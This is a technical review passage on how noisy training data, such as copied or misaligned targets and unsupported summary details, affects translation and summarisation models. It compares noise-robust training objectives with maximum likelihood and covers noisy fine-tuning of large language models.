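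Source length is also a doubtful measure of how far the source determines the output. A short English sentence largely fixes its German translation, while a long article allows many different summaries. The results for the clean models fit this view, since the translation model was more certain of its references (2.55) than the summarisation model (3.39).

Peng and Jin acknowledge that comparing different tasks is difficult. Their two datasets also differ in language, output length and how much of the target repeats the source. A half-trained translator and a half-trained summariser may not produce equally bad text. Training the summariser on shortened articles paired with the same faulty summaries would test the explanation more directly.

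Part of the damage probably comes from losing clean pairs. By Bansal and colleagues' fitted formula, halving a small English–German corpus raises the loss by about 21%, which would be two thirds of the rise in loss seen in translation. Training on the clean half alone would show how much the faulty targets added.

The rise in NLL is large for this type of noise, although Peng and Jin call these models remarkably resilient. As with copied targets, a model that learned the mixture perfectly would incur extra loss from the noise only about once per target, at most ln 2, or 0.69. Spread over a 60-token summary, that is about 0.01 per token, and the observed rises are more than fifty times larger. Peng and Jin report no BLEU or ROUGE scores for these runs, so it is unknown whether the output got worse to the same degree.

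They also cite image generators as evidence for the role of the source. These models must produce a whole picture from only a label, such as "cat". When half the training labels were wrong, the share of pictures that matched the requested label fell from 94% to 41%, a much larger drop than in the accuracy of image classifiers. But a generator that learned this data perfectly would produce a wrong picture about half the time, because half of the pictures labelled "cat" showed something else. A classifier picks the single most likely label, and random errors rarely change which one that is. Much of the difference therefore comes from comparing sampled output with a best guess.

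The GPT-2 results have a simpler explanation. When the wrong tokens are random, fitting them can raise even a perfect learner's NLL by ln(1+r). At the four noise levels in the table, ln(1+r) is 0.10, 0.26, 0.41 and 0.69, and GPT-2's NLL rose by 0.11, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.79. Fitting the noise therefore accounts for most of the increase at every level, not only at 50%.

The noise in this experiment was also milder than in real faulty text, because Peng and Jin corrupted only the token the model had to predict and left the preceding words correct.

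## Training objectives designed to resist noise, compared with maximum likelihood

Goyal and Durrett needed a detector, trained on hand-labelled summaries, to decide which words to skip. Robust objectives instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to the training targets to estimate which are faulty, then skip those or reduce their weight. Li and colleagues compared three such objectives (loss truncation, TaiLr and their own Error Norm Truncation) with maximum likelihood on the same noisy translation data. How much the objectives helped depended heavily on the kind and amount of noise.

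### Why improbable tokens have so much influence

The gradient of the maximum likelihood loss on a target token is −∇p/p, where p is the model's probability for that token. Dividing by p gives improbable tokens more weight. Faulty tokens are usually improbable, so they have a large but bounded effect on the network's updates.

The gradient is limited because the network first gives every token in the vocabulary a score and then converts the scores to probabilities. Under maximum likelihood, the gradient on the target token's score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.999 at a probability of 0.001. A very improbable token therefore produces a gradient about ten times as large as a well-predicted one. This is still enough for a few faulty tokens to outweigh many good ones, since a trained model already predicts most tokens well.

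Random errors also make the updates erratic, which is how Peng and Jin explain why their noisiest GPT-2 runs needed larger batches.

MLE amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all possible outputs y.

Maximum likelihood training minimises the divergence KL(P‖Q), where P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the model's. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any target that occurs in the data, so the model must keep some probability for every training target, however bad it is.

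Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, illustrate the problem by fitting one bell curve to data with a large group of points and a small, distant one. Minimising KL divergence stretches the curve to cover both groups and puts its peak between them, where there is almost no data. Minimising total variation distance instead keeps the curve on the large group.

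### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TVD) between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. It also measures how easily someone could tell the model's text from the reference text. If a judge sees one text that is equally likely to come from either source, even the best possible judge is wrong in (1 − TVD)/2 of cases. A TVD of 0.2 therefore means 40% errors, and a TVD of 0 means 50%, the same as guessing.

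Suppose 5% of training pairs are faulty, and a model reproduces the clean pairs perfectly but assigns zero probability to the faulty targets. Its total variation distance (TVD) from the training data is 0.05, while its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is infinite. Faulty pairs can never add more to the TVD than their share of the data.

A flexible enough model could still minimise TVD and copy, because a model that reproduces the noisy data exactly, copies included, has a TVD of 0. The bell curve resists the distant group only because one curve cannot fit both groups. Nobody can compute TVD for real text, since the true probability of a target is unknown, and much of the resistance of the objectives below comes from how they approximate TVD.

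### Loss truncation: skipping whole examples

Kang and Hashimoto prove that MLE on part of the data can still limit the TVD from all of it. If a share c of the data is left out, then

TVD² ≤ ½ KL(remaining data ‖ model) + 2c + c²

The bound holds for any choice of what to leave out, so they leave out the examples with the highest loss. Training has three steps:

1. Train on everything with MLE for a while, because losses say little about quality at the start.
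2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that a share c of them exceeds.
3. Continue training, but skip every example whose loss is above the cutoff, and update the cutoff regularly.

The bound is a weak guarantee. With c at 0.1 and a perfect fit to the remaining data, it only shows that the TVD is below 0.46. With c above about 0.41, the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible TVD, so it guarantees nothing. Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6 in their main experiment, so the case for the method there depends on the experimental results.

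They chose high loss as the criterion after labelling 300 headlines from the Gigaword news data by hand. Of these, 35% contained facts missing from the source. Those headlines had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40. These losses are totals over the whole headline, so a long headline can have a high loss without being faulty.

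For the main test, they trained a recurrent headline model and asked people to rate its output. They combined the ratings with model probabilities into a score called HUSE, which is 1 when the model's headlines are indistinguishable from real ones. Sampling from the truncated model scored 0.58, against 0.55 for the MLE model. The truncated model did better on the quality part of the score (0.70 against 0.58) but worse on the diversity part (0.88 against 0.98).

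To get more reliable headlines, Kang and Hashimoto also sampled many outputs from their model and kept only the most probable tenth. Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. These headlines averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for maximum likelihood with beam search and 3.63 for the real headlines. Kang and Hashimoto did not apply the same selection to the maximum likelihood model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the training objective.

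MLE with beam search still had the highest ROUGE-L (41.4, against 40.9 for the best truncated setting). As with cleaned summarisation data, the higher score may only mean that its output matched the faulty references more closely.

On the E2E restaurant descriptions, loss truncation raised BLEU from 64 to 72. The best result came from skipping 90% of the examples, far more than could have been seriously faulty, so some of the benefit probably comes from concentrating on typical descriptions, which also improves overlap with the references.

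### TaiLr: reducing the weight of improbable tokens

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, apply total variation distance (TVD) to single tokens. They prove that the TVD between two distributions over whole texts is at most the expected sum of the TVDs at each token. The true distribution at each step is unknown, so they replace it with a one-hot distribution, which gives probability 1 to the token in the training data and 0 to all others. The TVD between that and the model's prediction is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training data.

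The gradient of 1 − p is −∇p, without the factor 1/p. However, minimising 1 − p removes legitimate variety along with rare errors. If "report" follows a given context in 60% of cases and "document" in 40%, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "report" all the probability.

Ji and colleagues therefore mix the one-hot distribution with the model's own prediction, using a setting γ between 0 and 1. The resulting loss, which they call TaiLr, is

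L = − Σₜ wₜ log pₜ, with wₜ = pₜ / (γ + (1 − γ) pₜ)

Training treats the weight w as a constant when computing the gradient, which is −∇p / (γ + (1 − γ)p). The denominator cannot fall below γ, so when γ is 0.1, the multiplier on ∇p never exceeds 10 in magnitude. Setting γ to 0 gives MLE, and setting it to 1 gives the 1 − p objective.

The table shows the push on the target token's score under each setting.

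| Model's probability for the target | MLE (γ = 0) | TaiLr, γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A model at the start of training finds every token improbable, so Ji and colleagues also set a minimum for the weight.

TaiLr suppresses rare noise more strongly than common noise. Suppose only two tokens can follow a context, a correct one and a faulty one. If the faulty token occurs 10% of the time, a model trained with MLE learns to assign it a probability of 10%, while one trained with TaiLr, with γ at 0.1 and no minimum weight, assigns it about 1%. If the faulty token occurs 30% of the time, the TaiLr model assigns it about 26%.

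Ji and colleagues tested the objective on three existing datasets without adding noise. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Measure | MLE | Loss truncation | TaiLr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English talks | BLEU | 34.27 | 34.48 | 35.05 |
| Gigaword headlines | ROUGE-1 | 38.24 | 38.62 | 38.82 |
| Gigaword headlines | ROUGE-L | 35.70 | 35.85 | 36.24 |
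| Stories from a title | MAUVE | 56.42 | 45.35 | 64.64 |

TaiLr scored less than one point higher than maximum likelihood on translation and headline generation. Loss truncation did badly on story generation because it skipped long examples, which have a high total loss, so the model wrote stories that were too short.

The best γ was around 0.1 for translation and around 0.00001 for story generation. With γ at 0.00001, the weight stays close to 1 unless the model gives a token a probability of around 1 in 100,000 or less. TaiLr therefore barely differs from MLE on open-ended text, where many good words are improbable.

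### Error Norm Truncation: skipping confident contradictions

Loss truncation and TaiLr judge a target only by its own probability, which can be low for two reasons. The model may be unsure because many words would fit, or it may be nearly certain of a different word. Li and colleagues designed Error Norm Truncation to skip tokens in the second case only. It measures the distance between the model's prediction and the one-hot distribution:

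error norm = √((1 − p)² + Σ q²)

Here q is the probability of each token other than the target. If the target has a probability of 0.01, its loss is 4.6.

- If the other 0.99 is spread evenly over 99 tokens, the error norm is √(0.99² + 99 × 0.01²) ≈ 1.00.
- If the other 0.99 is all on one token, the error norm is √(0.99² + 0.99²) ≈ 1.40.

The model might give the same low probability to a correct place name after "The committee met in" and to "Der" at the start of a target copied from the German source, where the model predicts "The". Both tokens would then have the same loss and the same TaiLr weight, so neither value can distinguish the correct token from the noise.

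The error norm is also the length of the gradient with respect to the network's output scores, so Error Norm Truncation skips the tokens for which this gradient is largest.

Li and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which tokens to skip. One skips the 10% of tokens with the highest error norms in each batch. The other skips every token with an error norm above a fixed threshold of 1.35, 1.38 or 1.40, where the maximum is √2, or about 1.41. When all the remaining probability is on one other token, these thresholds skip targets with a probability below about 4.5%, 2.4% and 1% respectively. A fixed threshold also removes the need for a separate first stage of MLE, because an untrained model spreads its probability so thinly that all error norms are close to 1, and the threshold skips nothing until the model makes confident predictions.

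Li and colleagues connect the error norm to TVD through a chain of inequalities:

½ × error norm ≤ 1 − p = TVD ≤ √(½ KL)

The paper writes the KL divergence from the model to the one-hot target. This is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to another token, so the last inequality would be uninformative. The divergence has to run from the one-hot target to the model, which makes it equal to the ordinary loss, −ln p.

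The chain does not explain why the error norm should work better than the loss. The TVD from a one-hot target is 1 − p, so it ranks tokens exactly as the loss does, as the paper's appendix shows. The error norm also depends on how the rest of the probability is distributed, so its advantage must come from there.

Li and colleagues found some direct evidence that this information helps. They marked the unsupported words in Kang and Hashimoto's 300 headlines and found that error norms separated them from the other words better than losses did. They also removed sentences from four translation corpora before training. With 60% removed, choosing the sentences to remove by error norm gave a BLEU score 0.88 points higher than choosing them by loss and 2.43 points higher than choosing them at random.

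### The English–French noise test

Li and colleagues took a million English–French pairs from OPUS-100, a multilingual collection, and added copied or misordered targets amounting to 10–50% of the clean data. They trained a Transformer on each mixture with each objective and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. The table shows BLEU scores, and those for Error Norm Truncation are from the version that skips 10% of tokens.

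| Noise added | MLE | Loss truncation | TaiLr | Error Norm Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Copied targets, 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Copied targets, 20% | 33.2 | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Copied targets, 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| Copied targets, 40% | 31.0 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Copied targets, 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Misordered targets, 10% | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
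| Misordered targets, 20% | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Misordered targets, 30% | 36.2 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 |
| Misordered targets, 40% | 35.8 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 |
| Misordered targets, 50% | 35.5 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.4 |

With 50% copied targets, loss truncation recovered 0.8 of the 7.9 points that maximum likelihood (MLE) lost, TaiLr recovered 1.7, and Error Norm Truncation recovered 3.8. With 10% copies, MLE beat all three by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Measured copying rates in real corpora are mostly below 10%, so there is little reason in these results to replace MLE because of copies alone.

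Even averaged over three runs, the scores do not change smoothly as noise increases. Error Norm Truncation, for example, improved by 0.5 when the copies rose from 10% to 20%. Li and colleagues don't report how much the individual runs differed, so gaps of about half a point, including most of those in the rows for misordered targets, are weak evidence. The 3.8-point gain at 50% copies is much larger.

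In the misordered results, loss truncation has exactly the same score as MLE at every noise level up to 40%, although the accompanying text reports an improvement at 10% and 20%. Either the method had almost no effect or the table contains a mistake.

Li and colleagues fixed the share of skipped tokens at 10% for Error Norm Truncation, but reported the best of several settings for loss truncation and TaiLr. This favours the two older methods, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain their lower scores at high noise.

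### Why loss truncation may miss copies

A model that has learned to copy assigns a low loss to copied targets. In the earlier worked example with a 20-token sentence, the copy had a probability of 0.075 and the best translation 0.010, giving total losses of 2.6 and 4.6. A real reference is usually less probable than the best translation, so its loss is higher still. Skipping the examples with the highest loss would therefore discard translations and keep copies. The initial stage of MLE training gives the model time to learn to copy.

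Error Norm Truncation evaluates each token separately, and in a copied target only the first few tokens are improbable. Skipping those tokens could stop the model from learning to start a copy, even if it trains on the rest. This would explain how skipping 10% of tokens can help when copies make up a third of the pairs. None of the experiments tests this explanation, but comparing the error norms of early and late tokens in copied targets would be a simple check.

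In the test, TaiLr did slightly worse than MLE at 10% copies, although the same reasoning suggests it should do well when copies are rare, since it almost removes a minority token in the two-token calculation. This may be because real sentences can start in many ways and the minimum weight limits the suppression, but Li and colleagues don't investigate the difference.

There are simpler remedies for copies: a language identifier can remove most of them before training, and minimum Bayes risk decoding reduces copying without retraining. The English–French test does not compare either method with the robust objectives, but a filter that removed nearly all the copies should bring the score close to 36.5, well above the best objective's 32.4.

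### Why MLE lost less than in 2018

Adding 10% copies lowered MLE's score by 1.6 points here and by 16 points in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment. At 50%, the scores fell by 7.9 and 24 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap, but nobody has tested them one at a time.

The change from a recurrent model to a Transformer is the most obvious explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole one, because Müller and Sennrich's Transformers also copied heavily with beam search at similar noise levels.

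Sentence length may matter more. A copy of the source sentence becomes more probable than the best translation only after enough tokens. Khayrallah and Koehn tested on news articles, whose sentences tend to be long, while the OPUS-100 examples that Li and colleagues print include short lines such as "Look for me in the end zone after this play." If most of the test sentences are that short, beam search will often finish before the copy becomes the more probable output.

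The training schedule could also affect how much noise harms a model. In Khayrallah and Koehn's experiments, systems trained on noisy data did better early in training and then collapsed, so a shorter run or an earlier checkpoint would have lost less quality.

The English–French data used as the clean baseline may already have contained noise. OPUS-6, the related corpus that Wang and colleagues cleaned, contained many targets left in the source language. If the English–French data had similar faults, they had already lowered the score of 36.5 measured with no added noise, and the measured damage from the added copies is smaller than the true damage. Retraining after removing all copies from the original million pairs would settle this.

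### Ordinary data without added noise

Results on web corpora better indicate how much a developer would gain from these objectives. Li and colleagues trained separate models on ParaCrawl data for three language pairs, with 13 to 55 million sentence pairs each, and tested them on the WMT'22 test sets.

| Language pair | MLE | Loss truncation | TaiLr | Error Norm Truncation, 10% of tokens | Error Norm Truncation, fixed threshold |
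|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
| English–Russian | 24.6 | 25.3 | 25.4 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| English–Chinese | 12.5 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 13.0 |

The best objective beat MLE by 0.5 to 0.9 points. It was TaiLr for Chinese and Error Norm Truncation for the other two languages.

For summarisation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, T5-small and BART-base, on CNN/Daily Mail. The gains over MLE were at most about half a ROUGE point. Error Norm Truncation raised T5-small's ROUGE-L from 39.04 with MLE to 39.57, but it lowered BART-base's ROUGE-2 from 20.59 to 20.29. TaiLr scored below MLE on every measure. ROUGE can't show whether any of the objectives reduced unsupported statements.

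All three objectives have a setting that controls how much to remove, and the right value depends on the noise rate, which developers rarely know. Kang and Hashimoto's setting of 60% was nearly twice the share of faulty headlines in their sample. When the added copies equal 50% of the original data, a third of all pairs are faulty, so loss truncation could not have removed them all at any of the shares Li and colleagues tried (5%, 10% and 20%).

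Rare but correct text is also at risk, because an unusual name, a technical term or a sentence in a dialect can contradict a confident prediction just as an error does. One result suggests that the damage is limited. When Li and colleagues trained a single model on English–French and a smaller English–Galician corpus, Error Norm Truncation raised the Galician score from 27.4 to 28.1 and left the French score almost unchanged. However, these scores measure performance on each language as a whole, not on rare words.

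### Loss truncation and invented details

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan tested whether loss truncation reduces unsupported details, the fault it was meant to fix. They fine-tuned BART on five datasets and counted the outputs that contained a name, number, date or medical term missing from the source. MedEasi and ASSET are collections of simplified sentences, and Cochrane pairs medical abstracts with plain summaries. The entity version of loss truncation decides which examples to skip using only the loss on names, numbers and similar words. For the last column, they removed target sentences that contained unsupported details and then trained with MLE.

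| Dataset | MLE | Loss truncation | Entity version | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% |

Loss truncation reduced invented details on every dataset, but on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum most outputs still contained at least one. Flores and Cohan found that this was because faulty and sound examples often had similar losses. After one pass through the data, faulty examples had an average loss of 0.65 on Cochrane, against 0.44 for sound ones, but on the other four datasets the gap was between 0.006 and 0.048, too small for a cutoff to separate the two groups. The gap is small because most words in a faulty summary are ordinary, and these words largely determine its average loss.

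The entity version avoids this by ignoring the ordinary words, and it worked well on Cochrane and ASSET. But it also cut the ROUGE-L score on Cochrane from 44.7 to 21.8, so the summaries had changed in other ways too.

On CNN/Daily Mail, removing the faulty sentences worked much better than any change of objective, raising ROUGE-L from 29.9 to 34.5. Cleaning discarded fewer than 2,000 of the 287,113 examples completely. The comparison favours cleaning somewhat, because Flores and Cohan used the same rule for spotting unsupported details to clean the data and to measure the result. They also report single runs, and their starting model had already trained on XSum, including its faulty examples.

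### Token selection in language models

Since 2025, researchers have developed many similar objectives for fine-tuning large language models on example answers. Most are meant to preserve skills the model already has, and treat improbable tokens as a threat to those skills whether or not the tokens are errors.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. This is the same weight as TaiLr's with γ at 1, although its justification comes from reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) applies that weight only to tokens below a probability cutoff and gives the others full weight. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) skips the improbable tokens, which is loss truncation applied to tokens, and reports less damage to skills outside the training task.

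In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared the maximum likelihood loss, −log p, with −p, which differs from the token-level total variation distance by a constant. Which loss worked better depended on how well the pretrained model already predicted the training answers.

| Task | Typical probability of a training token before fine-tuning | Model | MLE | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
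| Mathematics, average of five tests | about 0.8 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions, average of ten tests | about 0.5 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles made of text symbols, exact answers | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Skipping tokens with a probability below 0.2 worked about as well as −p in mathematics. On the puzzles, −p failed completely because nearly every correct token was improbable and so had almost no weight. MLE also consistently gave better results for fine-tuning models to follow instructions in low-resource languages.

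Objectives that give less weight to improbable words would slow learning in translation into small languages, because a model with little knowledge of the target language assigns low probability even to correct words. Developers could get a rough idea of which objective to choose from the average probability of the training tokens, which takes one pass through the data to compute.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction behind Error Norm Truncation. It calls a token a "confident conflict" if the model gives it a low probability and is confident in another token. The method multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Entropy is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens, so confident conflicts get small weights. In the worked example, where the target has a probability of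 0.01, the weight is about 0.02 if one other token has the remaining probability, and close to 1 if 99 tokens share it.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on mathematics with MLE raised its average mathematics score from 68.3 to 69.4 but lowered its score on general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. The entropy-weighted loss reached 69.3 in mathematics and 80.1 on the general tests. DFT, which weights by probability alone, lowered the mathematics score to 63.5.

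The DFT result seems to contradict the mathematics row of the table, where an almost identical objective beat MLE by a wide margin. The studies used different models and data. Diao and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, and trained only on answers they had checked to be correct. A plausible explanation is that there were few errors to remove, so down-weighting improbable tokens mainly removed useful information, but neither study tests this.

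*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) makes the opposite choice and removes the ordinary loss from tokens where the model is uncertain, arguing that they produce large, unstable updates. An uncertain token produces a larger gradient than one the model predicts correctly and confidently, but a smaller gradient than a confident conflict (1.00 against 1.40 in the worked example). *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) argues for using probability and entropy together, because weighting by entropy alone favours filler words like "umm", which can occur almost anywhere.

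Other methods identify bad tokens by criteria other than low probability. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, judge each token by how a model update affects it. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) also counts tokens the model has already learned well as noise, since they teach it nothing new. Removing this kind of noise, which is redundancy, could leave a copied or invented word in place.

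Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that most of these methods give each token a weight of zero or more, which can shrink or enlarge the token's update but cannot reverse harmful behaviour the model has already learned. Their method first fine-tunes the model with ordinary MLE, freezes the result, and then learns where to weaken, reverse or strengthen the changes that fine-tuning made. It beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points on mathematics tests with three models. However, its training signal is the model's own certainty, and a model that has learned to copy is very certain of each next word once a copy has begun.

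## Noise in the pretraining and fine-tuning of large language models

A translation model trained from scratch learns the words and grammar of both languages, and how to translate between them, from its sentence pairs alone. A large language model first learns the languages in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a huge amount of ordinary text, and is then fine-tuned on translations or summaries.

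Noise can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains garbled pages, boilerplate and spam, mixed into billions or trillions of good tokens. A fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand pairs, and its faults are mostly familiar, such as misaligned pairs and unsupported references.

### How few pairs a pretrained model needs

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model from 2023, on between 16 and about 75,000 sentence pairs covering ten translation directions to and from English. With 32 pairs, three or four per direction, the model translated as well as or better than three general-purpose chat models of the same size. Increasing the number of pairs from 32 to 1,024 raised its COMET score by 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and increasing it to 75,000 added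 another 0.5.

Three or four sentences are too few to teach a model Japanese or Czech, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that Llama-2 could already translate after pretraining, and that the pairs mainly showed it what kind of answer to give. Two further results support this. After training on 1,024 pairs in a single direction, German to English, the model translated the other languages into English almost as well as one trained on all ten directions. Training on Icelandic and Hausa, which Llama-2 had hardly seen in pretraining, brought only modest gains in those languages, and the model produced Icelandic and Hausa words that often had the wrong meaning.

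If fine-tuning pairs mainly demonstrate the task to a pretrained model, losing some clean pairs should matter less than it does for a model trained from scratch, but misleading pairs could matter more. A pretrained model can also start copying its input after fine-tuning on clean data with no copied targets. Versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned only on translations into English did badly when asked to translate into other languages, and often just repeated the source sentence.

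### Learning to translate badly

To test faulty data, Zhu and colleagues replaced one side of every training pair with machine translation. In one version, a program translated whole sentences, which gave readable text with some errors. In the other, it translated word by word. They did this for German and Hausa, on the source or target side, with 32 or 1,024 pairs.

Noise on the target side lowered translation quality sharply, and word-by-word German targets did the most harm. The model learned to translate literally, even in directions that the noisy data did not contain. After training from English to German, it translated the German sentence "Das finde ich ehrlich gesagt sehr ärgerlich" into English as "The find I honestly said very annoying", while the model trained on clean pairs produced "I find that really annoying". The model trained on noisy data also translated literally from Chinese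 to English.

Literal translation is a consistent pattern that a model fluent in German can recognise and copy. All the training targets followed this pattern, so training did not favour any other way of translating. Zhu and colleagues found that 32 pairs could be enough for the damage to appear.

Word-by-word Hausa targets did less harm, especially when the model translated out of English. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's Hausa is too weak for it to detect the errors, so it learns little beyond the fact that the task is translation. This is plausible, but they left Hausa out of the test because the model translated it so poorly before fine-tuning. The result therefore shows that the bad Hausa did little harm to translation in other languages, but not that a model can learn good Hausa from it.

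Source-side noise did much less damage than target-side noise, as it did in models trained from scratch. When the model translated out of English, noisy sources often gave better results than clean ones. Training with English as the only target language had led the model to misinterpret the task, and the noise seems to have weakened that tendency.

### Unrelated targets

Zhu and colleagues made every pair faulty, whereas most real fine-tuning sets mix good and bad pairs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tests such mixtures on 20,000 English–French pairs from Tatoeba, a collection of short example sentences. It replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the French targets with unrelated French sentences and, in separate runs, adds typing or grammar errors to the English sources. The table shows BLEU on 1,000 clean test sentences.

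| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean pairs | 20% unrelated targets | 30% | 40% | 40% with source typos | 40% with source grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.31 | 5.08 | 3.79 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 18.34 | 44.80 | 43.52 | 42.44 | 42.68 | 44.48 | 44.18 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 16.57 | 51.95 | 51.86 | 49.95 | 50.37 | 52.04 | 52.66 |

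When 40% of the training targets were unrelated to their sources, Llama-2 lost 3% of its score, Qwen2 lost 5% and GPT-2 lost 64%. The two larger models still had 12,000 good pairs, and Zhu and colleagues needed only 32. The bad targets were also spread over many sentences, so no single bad target could outweigh the right translation.

GPT-2 learned from mostly English text, so it had to learn French from these pairs, much like a model trained from scratch. That may explain why noise lowered its score so much, although Zhu and colleagues found noise less harmful when it was in a language the model barely knew. They measured the effect on other languages, while this experiment tested the language the noise was in. GPT-2's score of 5 on clean pairs is too low for practical use, so its collapse is weak evidence of how noise affects working systems.

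The source errors changed the scores of the two larger models by −0.8 to +1.2 points across all three noise levels. The errors were light, with typos in about one word in ten of each chosen sentence, or roughly 4% of all source words at the heaviest setting. The grammar errors swapped pairs such as "is" and "are" or "a" and "an", so they could only affect sentences containing those words. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) goes further, perturbing between 25% and 100% of the instructions in a training set. Its results suggest that such training can make a model handle messy requests better, much as misspelled sources do for translation models trained from scratch.

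Small gaps between scores in the table should be treated with caution, because each score comes from one run. Both larger models did slightly better with 40% unrelated targets than with 30%, probably by chance. The study used other random seeds to repeat one experiment, which tested sentiment classification of reviews with 40% of the training labels wrong. Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% in three runs, compared with about 94% with clean labels.

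Sentiment classification is a harder test than translation in one respect, because with only two labels all the noise favours the same wrong answer, as it does with copied targets. At 40% noise, small differences between runs can push the model towards the right or the wrong answer. The translation scores are probably more stable, but the study did not repeat those runs.

The models differed in training as well as size. GPT-2 was trained for 30 passes over the data, Llama-2 for ten and Qwen2 for three. All of GPT-2's parameters were updated, while the other two models were trained with QLoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. Training GPT-2 with the added-matrix method gave nearly the same result on sentiment (73.9% against 75.5% at the heaviest noise), but the study included no such comparison for translation.

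### Where the noise changes the network

The same study compared the layers of each noisy model with those of the model fine-tuned on clean data. Each layer of a network turns every token into a vector, and later layers build on earlier ones. To see at which layers a model could predict the translation, the researchers converted the vectors at every layer directly into word predictions. Early layers mostly could not predict the first word of the translation, but later layers could.

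They then compared the vectors of the two models using CKA, which measures how closely the patterns of similarity among test sentences match in two networks and equals 1 when they match exactly. Unrelated targets changed the vectors more than source errors did, and the change was generally largest in the later layers, where the models form their answers. Qwen2's translation model was an exception. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the changes, since clean models trained with different seeds scored at least 0.89 against each other, while noisy ones scored between 0.11 and 0.42.

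Attention changed much less. The noisy models put slightly different weights on the input words, but the order of importance stayed nearly the same. Noise therefore seems to change how the later layers process information more than which words the network attends to.

These vector shifts have limited use as a diagnosis. They also occurred for test sentences where the model's answer stayed the same, so a large shift does not mean worse output. The researchers did not restore or freeze the affected layers to see whether that would undo the damage.

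### Cleaning fine-tuning data for newer models

Llama-2 and GPT-2 are old models, and Tatoeba sentences are short. In *ReMova*, Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, using 2026 models to translate from English into Belarusian. They had about 169,000 training pairs, including some repeats, mostly from web pages and film subtitles.

Belarusian training data is noisy in an unusual way. Many texts mix in Russian words or come from old machine translation, and writers use two competing spelling standards. The team's cleaning program corrected common errors and removed sentence pairs if a spell-checker rejected too many of their words or a similarity score suggested they were badly matched. Even Tatoeba, which volunteers wrote, shrank from 8,980 pairs to 6,749, partly because the program also removed duplicates and very short pairs.

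One study fine-tuned the translation model NLLB, the general language model Gemma-4, and TranslateGemma, a Gemma model that Google had already trained for translation. It fine-tuned each model twice, once on cleaned data and once on the same amount of unfiltered data from the same sources, so the difference in results comes from the quality of the data.

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered pairs | Cleaned pairs |
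|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) | BLEU | 27.2 | 29.2 | 31.2 |
| NLLB | COMET | 86.7 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| Gemma-4 (12 billion) | BLEU | 25.2 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Gemma-4 | COMET | 84.8 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
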